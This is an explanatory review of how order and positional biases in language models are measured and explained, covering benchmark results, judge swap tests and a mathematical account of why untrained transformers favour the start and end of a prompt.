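# Which order and positional biases in language models persist after fine-tuning

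## What order biases are and what it means for one to persist

Order biases are changes in a language model's output caused by the arrangement of its input rather than the content. For example, one question in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, asks which input is not allowed in an SR latch (a small memory circuit) built from NOR gates. The options are the four combinations of S and R, and the correct one, S=1 and R=1, is option D. Suppose a model answers D, but picks a different combination when S=1, R=1 becomes option A. Only the order has changed, so the model may have chosen D the first time because of its position.

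*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses the latch question as its illustration and applies this kind of test to the whole benchmark, moving every correct answer to the same letter. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the options in their original order, 68.2% when every correct answer was A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was D. Falcon-40B-Instruct showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38.3% with the correct answers at A and 69.1% with them at D.

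At least two biases could produce such numbers. Position bias is a change in a model's output caused by where content appears in the prompt. Label bias is a preference for an option's name, such as "A", regardless of the option's content or position. An ordinary question cannot separate the two because the last option is always D. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided D as the correct answer moved between positions, but its method could not show whether they were avoiding the letter or the position.

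Zheng and colleagues separated label bias from position bias by changing the option letters. In one version they assigned the letters out of order (B, D, A, C), so that a letter no longer indicated an option's position. In another they removed the letters and had the model answer with the text of an option. They measured imbalance as the standard deviation of four accuracies, one each for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 with normal letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. Most of the apparent order effect in that model was therefore label bias. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B kept a pronounced imbalance even without letters, and that remainder is position bias.

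Position bias also has a direction. Primacy is extra weight given to the start of the input, and recency is extra weight given to its end. (The latch question contains one more trap, the word "not". Passing over it is a negation error, which has nothing to do with position but raises the same question about what training can change.)

### How a model reads a prompt

Most chat models are decoder-only transformers. They process a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

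Tokens exchange information only through attention. In each layer, every token compares itself with the tokens available to it, and each comparison yields a score. The layer converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and mixes the tokens' content in those proportions. In the notation of Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, the weight that token i puts on token j is

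A_ij = exp(z_ij) / Σ_k exp(z_ik)

where z_ij is the score for the pair and k runs over all the tokens that i may draw on. If all the scores are equal, the fifth token in a prompt takes one fifth of its mixture from each of the first five.

The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Training requires this mask because a model that could see the next token would learn nothing by predicting it. But the mask also gives earlier tokens more ways to affect the rest of the prompt. The first token can influence every later token, both directly and through the tokens in between, while the last token can influence only itself. Tokens in a document placed before the question also can't draw on the question.

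The end of the prompt also has an advantage, because the model makes its prediction from the last token's representation at the final layer. A residual connection carries a token's representation past a layer unchanged and adds the layer's output to it, so some of the last token's original content reaches the final layer however much the layers mix information between tokens.

The remaining part is positional encoding, which gives a model each token's position. Attention scores by themselves compare content and ignore distance. The common form, rotary encoding (RoPE), rotates the vectors that enter each comparison by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the score also depends on how far apart the two tokens are. The angle between the rotations is the same for tokens 3 and 7 as for tokens 103 and 107. Under simplifying assumptions, Wu and colleagues prove that RoPE lowers the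 weight on distant tokens within a layer, though much more gently than encodings that subtract an explicit penalty for distance.

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) model the mask, the residual path and the positional encoding as competing drifts. They find that the combined effect often favours both ends of the input over the middle.

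### How a model is trained

A new network has random weights. Pretraining adjusts them so that the network gets better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, describes the model's output as a conditional probability, P(token | preceding text). Janik used GPT-J, a model with about six billion parameters trained on 825 gigabytes of text. A model at this stage, called a base model, continues text but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant.

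Post-training is all training after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good responses to written instructions. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the update makes highly rated answers more likely. "Fine-tuning" is a looser term for any further training of an existing model, including a short run meant only to remove a bias.

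### The U-shaped curve

Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested his own memory in the nineteenth century, coined the term "serial-position effect" for people's tendency to recall the first and last items of a list best and the middle items worst. The usual explanation is that people rehearse the early items the most and still have the latest ones in short-term memory. Janik ran a similar test on GPT-J, giving it a list of 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar", then filler text, then a query about one of the people. Recall was high at both ends of the list and low in between.

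Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) made the pattern famous in machine learning with *Lost in the Middle*. For each of 2,655 real Google queries, they gathered a Wikipedia passage containing the answer and a set of related passages without it, then varied the position of the passage with the answer. With 20 passages in the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when that passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages, it answered 56.1% correctly, slightly more than when the passage with the answer came tenth.

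A curve like this is called U-shaped because accuracy or influence is high at both ends of the input and low in the middle. Liu and colleagues tested several simple explanations for it. The retrieved passages were sorted by relevance, so a model might have learned to favor the top of a list of search results. But the U remained when the researchers shuffled the irrelevant passages and told the model that the order was random. They also put the question both before and after the material to get around the causal mask. This brought every model to near-perfect accuracy on an artificial task, looking up a random key in a long list, but it barely changed the curve for real questions. The late arrival of the question is therefore not the main cause of the U on real questions.

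These scores all come from 2023 models and are a poor guide to current ones. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same 20-passage layout and found a spread of only 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 in English.

### Three measures

Li and colleagues define the position gap as the best accuracy minus the worst, as the correct item moves through every tested position:

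position gap = max(accuracy) − min(accuracy)

For GPT-3.5-Turbo with 20 passages, that is 75.8 − 53.8 = 22.0 points.

The Position Sensitivity Index, or PSI, uses the same two numbers as a ratio:

PSI = 1 − (worst score / best score)

For GPT-3.5-Turbo this gives 1 − 53.8/75.8 = 0.29. Zero means that position makes no difference. The index is common in research on retrievers, models that rank documents by how well they match a query. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, warn that PSI should be reported with the average score, because a retriever that does badly everywhere can have a low PSI. PSI can also hide differences in the size of the gap. A model that falls from 90% to 72% has the same PSI of 0.20 as one that falls from 10% to 8%, though the gaps are 18 points and 2 points. PSI can also vary with input length. In *PosIR*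 (2026), a retrieval benchmark, most models had a low PSI on short documents, but for several it rose markedly on long ones.

By these measures, the curve in the 20-passage results of Liu and colleagues was much deeper in some models than in others.

| Model (2023) | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Gap | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 22.0 | 0.29 |
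| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 16.1 | 0.23 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 4.5 | 0.08 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 4.2 | 0.07 |

Neither number contains the direction of the bias. LongChat's curve is mostly primacy, and MPT's leans towards the end.

Comparisons need a different measure, because often nobody knows the correct answer. Developers now use language models as judges, which read two answers and name the better one. The check is to show each pair twice, with the answers exchanged. The swap-flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same slot both times:

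swap-flip rate = B / N

Here B is the number of pairs on which the slot stayed the same and N is the total number of pairs. If a judge compares 100 pairs and picks the first slot in both orders on 22 of them and the second slot in both orders on 8, its swap-flip rate is 30%, made up of 22% primacy and 8% recency. The split matters as much as the total, because a judge that picked at random would have a swap-flip rate of about 50%, divided about evenly between primacy and recency.

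If swapping the order of two answers changes a judge's verdict, that is a useful warning that the verdict may be wrong, even when the judge favors neither position overall. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the verdicts of four judges matched the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping didn't change the winner, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where it did.

"Primacy" and "recency" describe how a judge behaves with a particular prompt, rather than fixed traits of the judge. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of news articles, with the article placed either before or after the two summaries. DeepSeek-V3.1 leaned towards the first summary when the article came before them and the second when it came after. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout,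 the judge favoured the position next to the article.

### What it can mean for a bias to persist

Suppose a developer trains a model further and the position gap shrinks. Whether the bias has persisted depends on where one looks.

The most obvious way to check whether a bias persists is to repeat the test after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues compared Llama-2 base models with the chat versions, which had undergone supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The gap was about 20 points in the 13-billion-parameter base model and about 10 in its chat version. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the extra training hardly changed the curve. The bias persists here in the plainest sense, which is that it still shows in the answers, whether or not it has become smaller.

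A bias can also disappear under the conditions that training covered and return outside them. Flan-UL2, whose encoder has no causal mask, had a gap of 1.9 points on inputs no longer than those in its training, but the U-shaped curve appeared on longer inputs. Language can matter as much as length. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B, when prompted to reason step by step, had a gap of 3.4 points on English multiple-choice questions and 27.5 points on Japanese ones. As far as the comparison shows, nobody had trained that model specifically against position bias, so the result isn't evidence that debiasing failed to transfer. It does show that a small gap in one setting doesn't guarantee a small gap in another.

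A bias is hardest to detect when it no longer affects a model's answers but remains inside the model. It can remain in the probabilities from which the answer comes. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared an instruction-tuned model's most probable first-token letter with the answer the model writes out, since a bias towards "A" in the probabilities may not appear in the written answer. A bias can also remain in the vectors within the network. Yu and colleagues trained retrievers towards new position preferences and found that the rankings changed accordingly, while traces of earlier tendencies remained in some models' internal representations. Such a trace may be harmless, or it may resurface if later training or an unusual prompt undoes whatever was offsetting it. Finding out would take a separate experiment.

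### Telling architecture from training

An architectural tendency is a bias that the network's structure produces before it has learned anything from data. The most direct evidence for one is finding it in a network with random weights. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, measured how strongly each of 2,048 input positions influences the final output of an untrained Qwen2-0.5B. The influence curve was U-shaped, and almost identical with rotary encoding on or off. An untrained network cannot answer questions, so the curve measures influence rather than accuracy, and Chowdhury does not claim otherwise. Finding the same curve in a base model would be much weaker evidence, because training on an enormous amount of text could also have produced it.

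The other sign of an architectural cause is a bias that keeps its direction regardless of the training data. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks on a matching task in which the useful item was equally likely to appear in any position. The networks still tended to do better when that item was at the start, and adding layers strengthened the bias. Agreement among commercial models is weaker evidence, because they were all trained on much the same internet text. News stories put the main facts first, so models trained on them could share a primacy bias that their architecture didn't cause.

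If training data causes a positional bias, the bias should favour the position where the evidence appeared in training. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight pretrained models, some with a causal mask and some without. They fine-tuned separate versions of each model on questions whose evidence was always at the beginning, middle or end of a document. All eight models became best at retrieving evidence near the position favoured by their training data. The version of Qwen3-0.6B trained on beginnings scored 0.672 (out of 1) for evidence near the start of a passage and 0.407 for evidence far into it, while the version trained on endings scored 0.415 and 0.702. Both versions had the same architecture, so architecture cannot explain the reversal.

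But a reversal shows only that data can change the bias, not whether the architecture also contributes to it. Wu and colleagues showed that the two can combine by training two-layer networks on data in which the useful item always stood either first or last. Networks with a causal mask and no positional encoding learned the skew towards the first position but not the skew towards the last. With an encoding added, they learned both and developed a U-shaped bias. The architecture therefore affected which skews in the data the networks could learn. Janik thinks GPT-J's curve comes mainly from the way people write, but also allows that the explanations may overlap. Primacy appeared throughout the Pythia family, which includes models of many sizes, but recency was much more regular in an earlier release, trained on a different schedule, than in the updated one.

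A bias that comes from a model's architecture is not necessarily permanent. The structure of an untrained network also makes it give nearly equal probability to every next word, and pretraining removes that tendency completely. Attention weights depend on what the network has learned, so training can in principle teach a token to draw heavily on a relevant passage in the middle of a prompt. Chowdhury says that the U is not insurmountable. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* claims only that the positions with little influence on the output also send back little signal during training, so ordinary next-token prediction only weakly corrects the bias against them. The dip in the middle was still there in the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B. Chowdhury leaves it to future experiments to test whether training aimed at the middle could remove it.

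## How much order still matters in current models

Tests published mostly in 2026, on models newer than those in *Lost in the Middle*, give conflicting results about how much position bias remains. On English exam questions, the position of the correct answer now makes little difference to the strongest models, at least when they reason before answering. But models of about the same age still repeatedly pick the same slot when they compare two summaries, or choose almost only from the top of a long list.

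### Exam questions and short searches

The small gaps come mainly from Li and colleagues, who repeated Zheng and colleagues' test on eight newer models, moving every correct answer to the same letter. The models range from 1.7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B) to 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek-V4) and include GPT-5.2. Each model answered under several prompts. With the plainest, it gave a letter immediately. Another prompt included five solved examples, and a third ended with "Let's think step by step", so that the model wrote out some reasoning before its answer. For Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, Li and colleagues took 25 questions from each of the 57 subjects in a translated MMLU, or 1,425 per language.

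The table gives the position gap in percentage points. The first three columns of figures are for English, and the results for the four other languages all use the step-by-step prompt. The gaps mix position bias with label bias, as in any ordinary multiple-choice test.

| Model | At once | Five examples | Step by step | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
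| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

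The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had the largest gap. After five solved examples, it lost 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B, compared with 15.3 without examples. The same examples raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points. Li and colleagues point out that the correct letters in a set of examples may be unevenly distributed, in which case the prompt itself creates a preference. A bias of this kind requires no training and should disappear when the examples are removed.

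Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, but their results support this more clearly at the ends of the size range than in the middle. When the models answered immediately, Qwen3-235B had nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had five times the gap of DeepSeek-V3.2, which is less than half its size.

Asking for reasoning had a more consistent effect. It reduced the gap in six of the eight models, and DeepSeek-V4's fell from 8.1 points to 1.5. GPT-5.2 stayed at 3.6, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 1.6 to 3.4. GPT-5.2's gap also rose to 8.1 when the prompt contained five examples with reasoning, the highest of any model under that prompt. This comparison is cleaner than the one between sizes because the model's weights are the same in both runs. After all of its training, DeepSeek-V4 still had an 8.1-point gap when it answered without reasoning first. The written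 reasoning kept most of that preference out of the final answer, but it can't have removed it from the weights.

The results in other languages are erratic. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese but only 6.0 in Arabic and Japanese. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic and less than 4 in the other languages. GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese is hard to attribute to a shortage of training text, an obvious explanation for differences between languages, because Chinese is so widely used. Only DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in all five languages.

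Differences of a point or two in the table mean little, because a position gap can never be negative and chance alone will push it above zero. The spikes of 20 points or more are far too large to be due to chance.

The second test used the 20-document layout of *Lost in the Middle*, with 500 questions in each of four languages. Averaged over the languages, the gap was 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 4.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. Most of the curves were still U-shaped, but shallow.

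GPT-5.2's gap is small compared with the 22.0 points of GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023, and some of that difference is surely progress. But the newer test is probably also easier at every position. In the 2023 test, the passages around the answer were related to the question, whereas Li and colleagues drew the other 19 documents at random from the same dataset, and unrelated documents are easier to rule out.

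Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in thinking mode, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, without being prompted to. DeepSeek-V3.2 became less sensitive to position in both tests. DeepSeek-V4 already showed little position bias on the exam questions without thinking mode, and its accuracy on them fell with it, perhaps because it overthought easy ones. On this evidence, they call thinking models "nearly immune to position bias".

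Thinking seems to help DeepSeek-V3.2 answer document questions by making it compare the documents with one another. A model that answers at once has no space to write out such a comparison. In 25 of 65 questions on which thinking helped, the version without thinking failed to reconcile conflicting documents. In another 18, it cited some documents but missed the most relevant one. The other 22 didn't show why thinking helped.

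### Tests that still find large effects

"Nearly immune" is a strong claim to base on two models from one company, and other work from 2026 gives reasons to doubt that it holds for other kinds of tasks.

*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev on BABILong, a benchmark in which the model must find a supporting sentence inside a long text. Jev chooses directly from a fixed set of options and writes no reasoning. The texts were about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens long. When the questions were grouped by the position of the supporting sentence, all three models showed a U-shaped accuracy curve with its lowest point near the middle, where Jev's accuracy fell to 80.4%. Restricting Jev's output to a choice therefore did not prevent the drop.

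*MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, shows a different pattern again. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, had to choose the sentence that fills a blank. They made the most errors when the blank came early in the report and fewer towards the end. In the same task, they also chose A and B, the first options in the list, too often. However, the early and late blanks were not the same, so the early ones may simply have been harder.

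When a list is long, a model can ignore most of it. Demir, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization*, asked models to find the strongest steel among 312 candidates by choosing one at a time and learning its measured strength after each choice. The researchers listed the remaining candidates in random order, so a candidate's position was unrelated to its strength. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still chose almost nothing beyond the first 100 positions. It needed 88 rounds on average to reach the best steel. Random choice needed 159, so the model clearly used some information about steel, but Gemma 4 31B, which picked from more of the list, needed 44.

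Order also affects the verdicts of models used as judges. Zarei and colleagues gave each of four judges 1,200 pairs of summaries of Guardian science articles. They held every summary to about a tenth of the article's length, because the longer summary had won 74% of the decided comparisons in an uncontrolled test. With length controlled, the swap-flip rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that rate when the article was placed before the summaries, picking the first summary in both orders on 52% of the pairs and the second in both orders on 1%.

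In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found an even more lopsided judge in Claude Haiku 4.5, which changed its verdict on 908 pairs of summaries when their order changed. It picked whichever summary came second both times on 794 of those pairs and whichever came first on only one. The other 113 followed neither pattern. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position, by 273 pairs to 27, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was nearly neutral, at 68 to 38.

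Zhang and colleagues put such preferences on a common scale with a simple model of the judge. Leaving ties aside,

log(odds of picking the first summary over the second) = 2θ + 2β

where θ is how much better the first summary is and β is the judge's preference for the first slot. Showing each pair in both orders identifies β, because the swap reverses the sign of θ and leaves β alone. The estimates were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If two summaries are equally good, θ is zero and only β remains. DeepSeek-V4-Flash would then favour the second summary by about 1.2 to 1, GPT-4o-mini by 3 to 1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 110 to 1.

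Models show a similar position bias when comparing stories, but in the opposite direction. In a benchmark that LechMazur (2026) posted on X in April, models picked the first-shown of two stories 63% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 at its "high" setting was the most sensitive to position. If the benchmark shows every pair in both orders and allows no ties, the share of first picks is 50% plus half the difference between primacy and recency, so primacy is 26 points above recency and the average swap-flip rate is at least 26%. A social media thread is a weak source, but this minimum is within the range that Zarei and colleagues found with different judges and texts.

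### Why the results disagree

Easy questions can hide a bias, because position can change a score only on questions that the model might get wrong. Suppose a model is certain of the answer to 95% of the questions in a test and picks A on all the others. Its bias on those others is as strong as possible, yet its position gap would be only 5 points. A gap of 1.5 points in such a model would be nearly a third of the maximum. MMLU has become easy for the best models, so a small gap on it may mean that the bias had few chances to appear.

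Shuffling the answer options barely changed the accuracy of two weaker reasoning models, although such models are often unsure and should show a clear order bias if uncertainty alone were enough to cause it. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, first in the original form and then with the five options shuffled. Two of them were small models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They answered 56.7% and 63.2% of the original questions correctly, and 57.5% and 63.1% after the shuffle.

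Those scores alone are weak evidence that the models have no letter preference. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters both before and after a shuffle, a model that favours A will gain on some questions, lose on others and end up with the same total. Stronger evidence is that no model chose any letter significantly more often than the others. Ku also found that the shuffle changed whether the small models were right on 25–30% of the questions. Much of that change is probably chance, since when these models were asked each question five times, they gave the same answer every time on fewer than half of the questions. A ceiling effect can explain some of the near-zero gaps in the strongest models, but the small models had plenty of room to show a letter preference and did not.

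A second possible explanation, with good evidence behind it, is that judges often face a choice with no clear right answer, so position decides. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between options with different average returns and risks, and their position bias was concentrated on pairs they valued almost equally. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Gemma 4 favoured what came first in all ten versions of a test, but much less when the wording was loaded. Between two versions that otherwise matched, loaded wording reduced the effect from 0.68 to 0.21 on a log-odds scale.

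The results for the summary judges only partly support this account. Zarei and colleagues think that judges fall back on position when they must name a winner and can't find a difference. But the pairs on which judges flipped were barely more alike than the rest, with an average similarity of 0.876 compared with 0.868, on a scale where 1 means the same text. Since nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases, this may only mean that the judges had too little to distinguish the summaries in either group.

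*Fragile Preferences* (2025) frames the open question as whether order only breaks ties between equally good answers, which does little damage, or also leads models to choose worse answers. Some evidence suggests that it does. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Claude Haiku 4.5 is undecided between two summaries only when the first is so much better that an unbiased judge would prefer it at odds of 110 to 1.

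*Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether models could choose an original research design over a version with a flaw, a choice with a right answer. Models often picked the original in only one order, usually when it came first. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible order effects even though it was among the best at noticing the flaw, with a rate of 92.0%, so near-ties alone can't explain the effect.

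The biased models may just not have been reasoning. The exam results make this plausible, and it fits two of the four judges. GPT-5-mini ran with minimal reasoning and had swap-flip rates of 27% and 49% in the two layouts, while GPT-OSS-120b reasoned at a medium setting and had the lowest rates, 24% and 25%. Some of GPT-OSS-120b's flips must be noise, because it doesn't always return the same verdict when it gets the same prompt twice. With the summaries before the article, its flips split almost evenly between the slots, 11% to 12%, as random flips would. With the article first, they split 19% to 6%, which looks like a real preference for one slot.

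Reasoning didn't prevent order effects in *Tampered ML* either. Several models wrote longer reasoning and reported less confidence when the original design came second. The effect was strongest in the Claude Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5 and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Order can therefore affect the reasoning even when the final answer is correct, and a test that records only answers will miss this.

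As a more direct remedy, Zarei and colleagues made the judges write an analysis of both summaries on each criterion before comparing them. When the judges still had to name a winner, this reduced disagreement between the two orders in only five of eight settings. For GPT-OSS-120b with the article first, it raised the disagreement rate from 33% to 41%. Allowing the verdict "equal" did not solve the problem by itself, and in one setting it made DeepSeek-V3.1 less consistent even though the judge almost never used it. Together, the two changes cut disagreement by 44–65% in every setting, without any training for consistency.

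But the judges became consistent largely by calling ties. They rated the summaries equal in both orders on 51–67% of the comparisons and picked the same winner both times on only 9–29%. The median remaining disagreement was 43% when the judges were asked which summary was more informative and 4% when they were asked which was more fluent. Reasoning seems to help most when a question has a definite answer, as an exam question does, and much less when the judge has to weigh one set of facts against another.

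The last explanation is length, and Demir and colleagues come closest to a controlled test of it. They also ran their search as a tournament, in which the model picked a winner from each batch of 20 candidates and the winners then met in new batches. The positional skew was much weaker, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the best steel in 33 rounds instead of 88. Other models, including Gemma 4 31B, did worse in the tournament, so short batches don't always improve choices. A batch of 20 also has both less text and fewer options, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two made the difference. Still, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was nearly neutral when judging between two summaries, so its severe bias in the search can't be a fixed property of the model.

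Text length affects the shape of the U as well as its depth. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) measured length as a share of the longest input a model accepts. The dip in the middle was strongest when the text filled up to half of that space. Beyond that, the advantage of the beginning faded while the advantage of the end held, so the U became a slope that favoured text nearer the end. Studies that test the same model at different lengths may therefore find different biases. Long inputs can't explain the judges' bias, because the judges read only one news article and two short summaries.

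None of the four explanations covers every result. The data suggest that judges flip mainly because there is no clear winner, and that the steel search is skewed mainly because of the length of the list. Missing reasoning matters on exam questions but much less in judging. The ceiling effect follows from arithmetic, but nobody has shown how much bias it hides in the strongest models.

### What released models cannot settle

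In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found stronger positional biases in newer models than in their predecessors. They studied evaluations based on several pieces of evidence. People may give more weight to early or to late evidence, and earlier work suggests that which they favor depends on whether they revise their view as each piece arrives or form it only at the end. The researchers tested whether timing affects models in the same way and found that many models diverged from the human pattern.

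This does not contradict Li and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Cekinmez and colleagues measured how far the order of the evidence sways an evaluation when it should make no difference, not whether a model can find a fact or pick the correct option. A new model could easily do better than its predecessor on MMLU and worse on this measure.

The models in all these tests are also no longer the newest. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The most recent closed models with an order test here are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all in *Tampered ML*, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6. Duan and colleagues included two GPT-6 models in their main benchmark, where both got about 80% of the questions right, but they reported results by position of the evidence only for Jev, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. The small gaps in GPT-5.2 and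 the large ones in Claude Haiku 4.5 may not persist in their successors.

Testing every current model would not by itself show why their gaps differ, because released models differ in size, training data and training method all at once. DeepSeek-V4 has more than twice as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3.2. Its average gap in the four languages other than English is much smaller, 2.6 points against 8.9, but its gap in English when it answers at once is much larger. Any of the changes between the two models could have caused either result. Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-32B are almost the same size, yet the gap in Japanese was more than seven times as large for Qwen3-30B.

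Switching reasoning on and off in a single model avoids this problem by keeping the training the same, so it can't show what the training did. Results like these show that order effects persist in finished models and where they are large. Finding the cause requires changing one thing at a time, in a proof or in models trained for the purpose.

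## What mathematics predicts before any training

Several researchers have calculated how strongly each position in a prompt should influence the output of an untrained network. Because the network has not yet learned from any data, any imbalance between positions must come from its architecture. The calculation is mostly repeated averaging, and an example with four tokens is enough to show the main effects.

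### Four tokens and two layers

Random weights produce random attention scores, which scatter around zero and don't favour any particular earlier token. With equal scores, token i puts a weight of 1/i on each token up to and including itself. In a real untrained network this is only roughly true, but Chowdhury argues that the approximation gets better as the vectors in each comparison get longer. For four tokens, the weights are:

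| | on token 1 | on token 2 | on token 3 | on token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Token 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The prediction comes from the last token, so the bottom row is the one to watch. After one layer it is flat, and no position has an advantage. The second layer averages the four vectors again, but by now they are mixtures. The first vector is still pure token 1, the second is half token 1, the third is one third token 1 and the fourth is one quarter. Token 1's share of the result is therefore

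(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.521

Token 2 is missing from the first vector, so its share is (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.271. Token 3 has a share of 0.146. Token 4 appears only in its own vector, so its share is 0.063. Each further layer repeats this step, which is a matrix multiplication by the same table.

Wu and colleagues explain the skew by counting routes. Over two layers, token 1's content can reach token 4 by four routes, one through each token, while token 4's own content has only one. Across H layers, the number of routes from a token d positions back is the binomial coefficient C(H−1+d, d). With 24 layers, token 4 has 2,600 routes from token 1, 300 from token 2, 24 from token 3 and one from itself.

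So far the example has no residual connections. Suppose that each layer now takes half of its output from attention and half from the token's old vector. Across two layers, a quarter of the signal skips attention both times, half passes through it once and a quarter passes through it twice. For token 4 this gives

1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.25 + 1/4 × 0.063 = 0.391

The same sum for the first three tokens gives 0.255, 0.193 and 0.161. With 0.391 for the last token, the influences form a U-shape. The tokens have no content in this example, and the causal mask is the network's only source of information about their positions.

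### A formula for any depth

Chowdhury published a closed form for any number of layers in March 2026. It leaves out the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, because they move nothing between positions. It also treats the prompt as so long that a position becomes a fraction x, from 0 at the start to 1 at the last token. H is the number of layers and α is the share of each layer's output that comes from attention (1/2 in the example). The influence of position x on the last token is

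ρ(x) = (1−α)^H · δ(1−x) + Σ_{r=1}^{H} C(H,r) · α^r · (1−α)^(H−r) · (ln(1/x))^(r−1) / (r−1)!

The first term represents the route that skips attention in every layer. Only the last token has such a route to the output, so the term is a spike at that position, written δ(1−x), with size (1−α)^H.

The sum covers every route that passes through attention at least once, grouped by the number of passes, r. C(H,r) counts the ways to choose r layers out of H, and the powers of α and 1−α weight each choice. The remaining factor describes how influence varies with position in the prompt. For r = 1 it equals 1 everywhere, so all positions have equal influence. For r = 2 it is ln(1/x), which falls from 4.6 at 1% of the way through the prompt to 0.69 halfway through and 0 at the end. As r increases further, the influence becomes more concentrated near the start.

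With two layers and α = 1/2, the formula becomes a spike of 0.25 at the last token plus 0.5 + 0.25 ln(1/x) across the prompt. The coefficients 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 are the same as in the four-token example.

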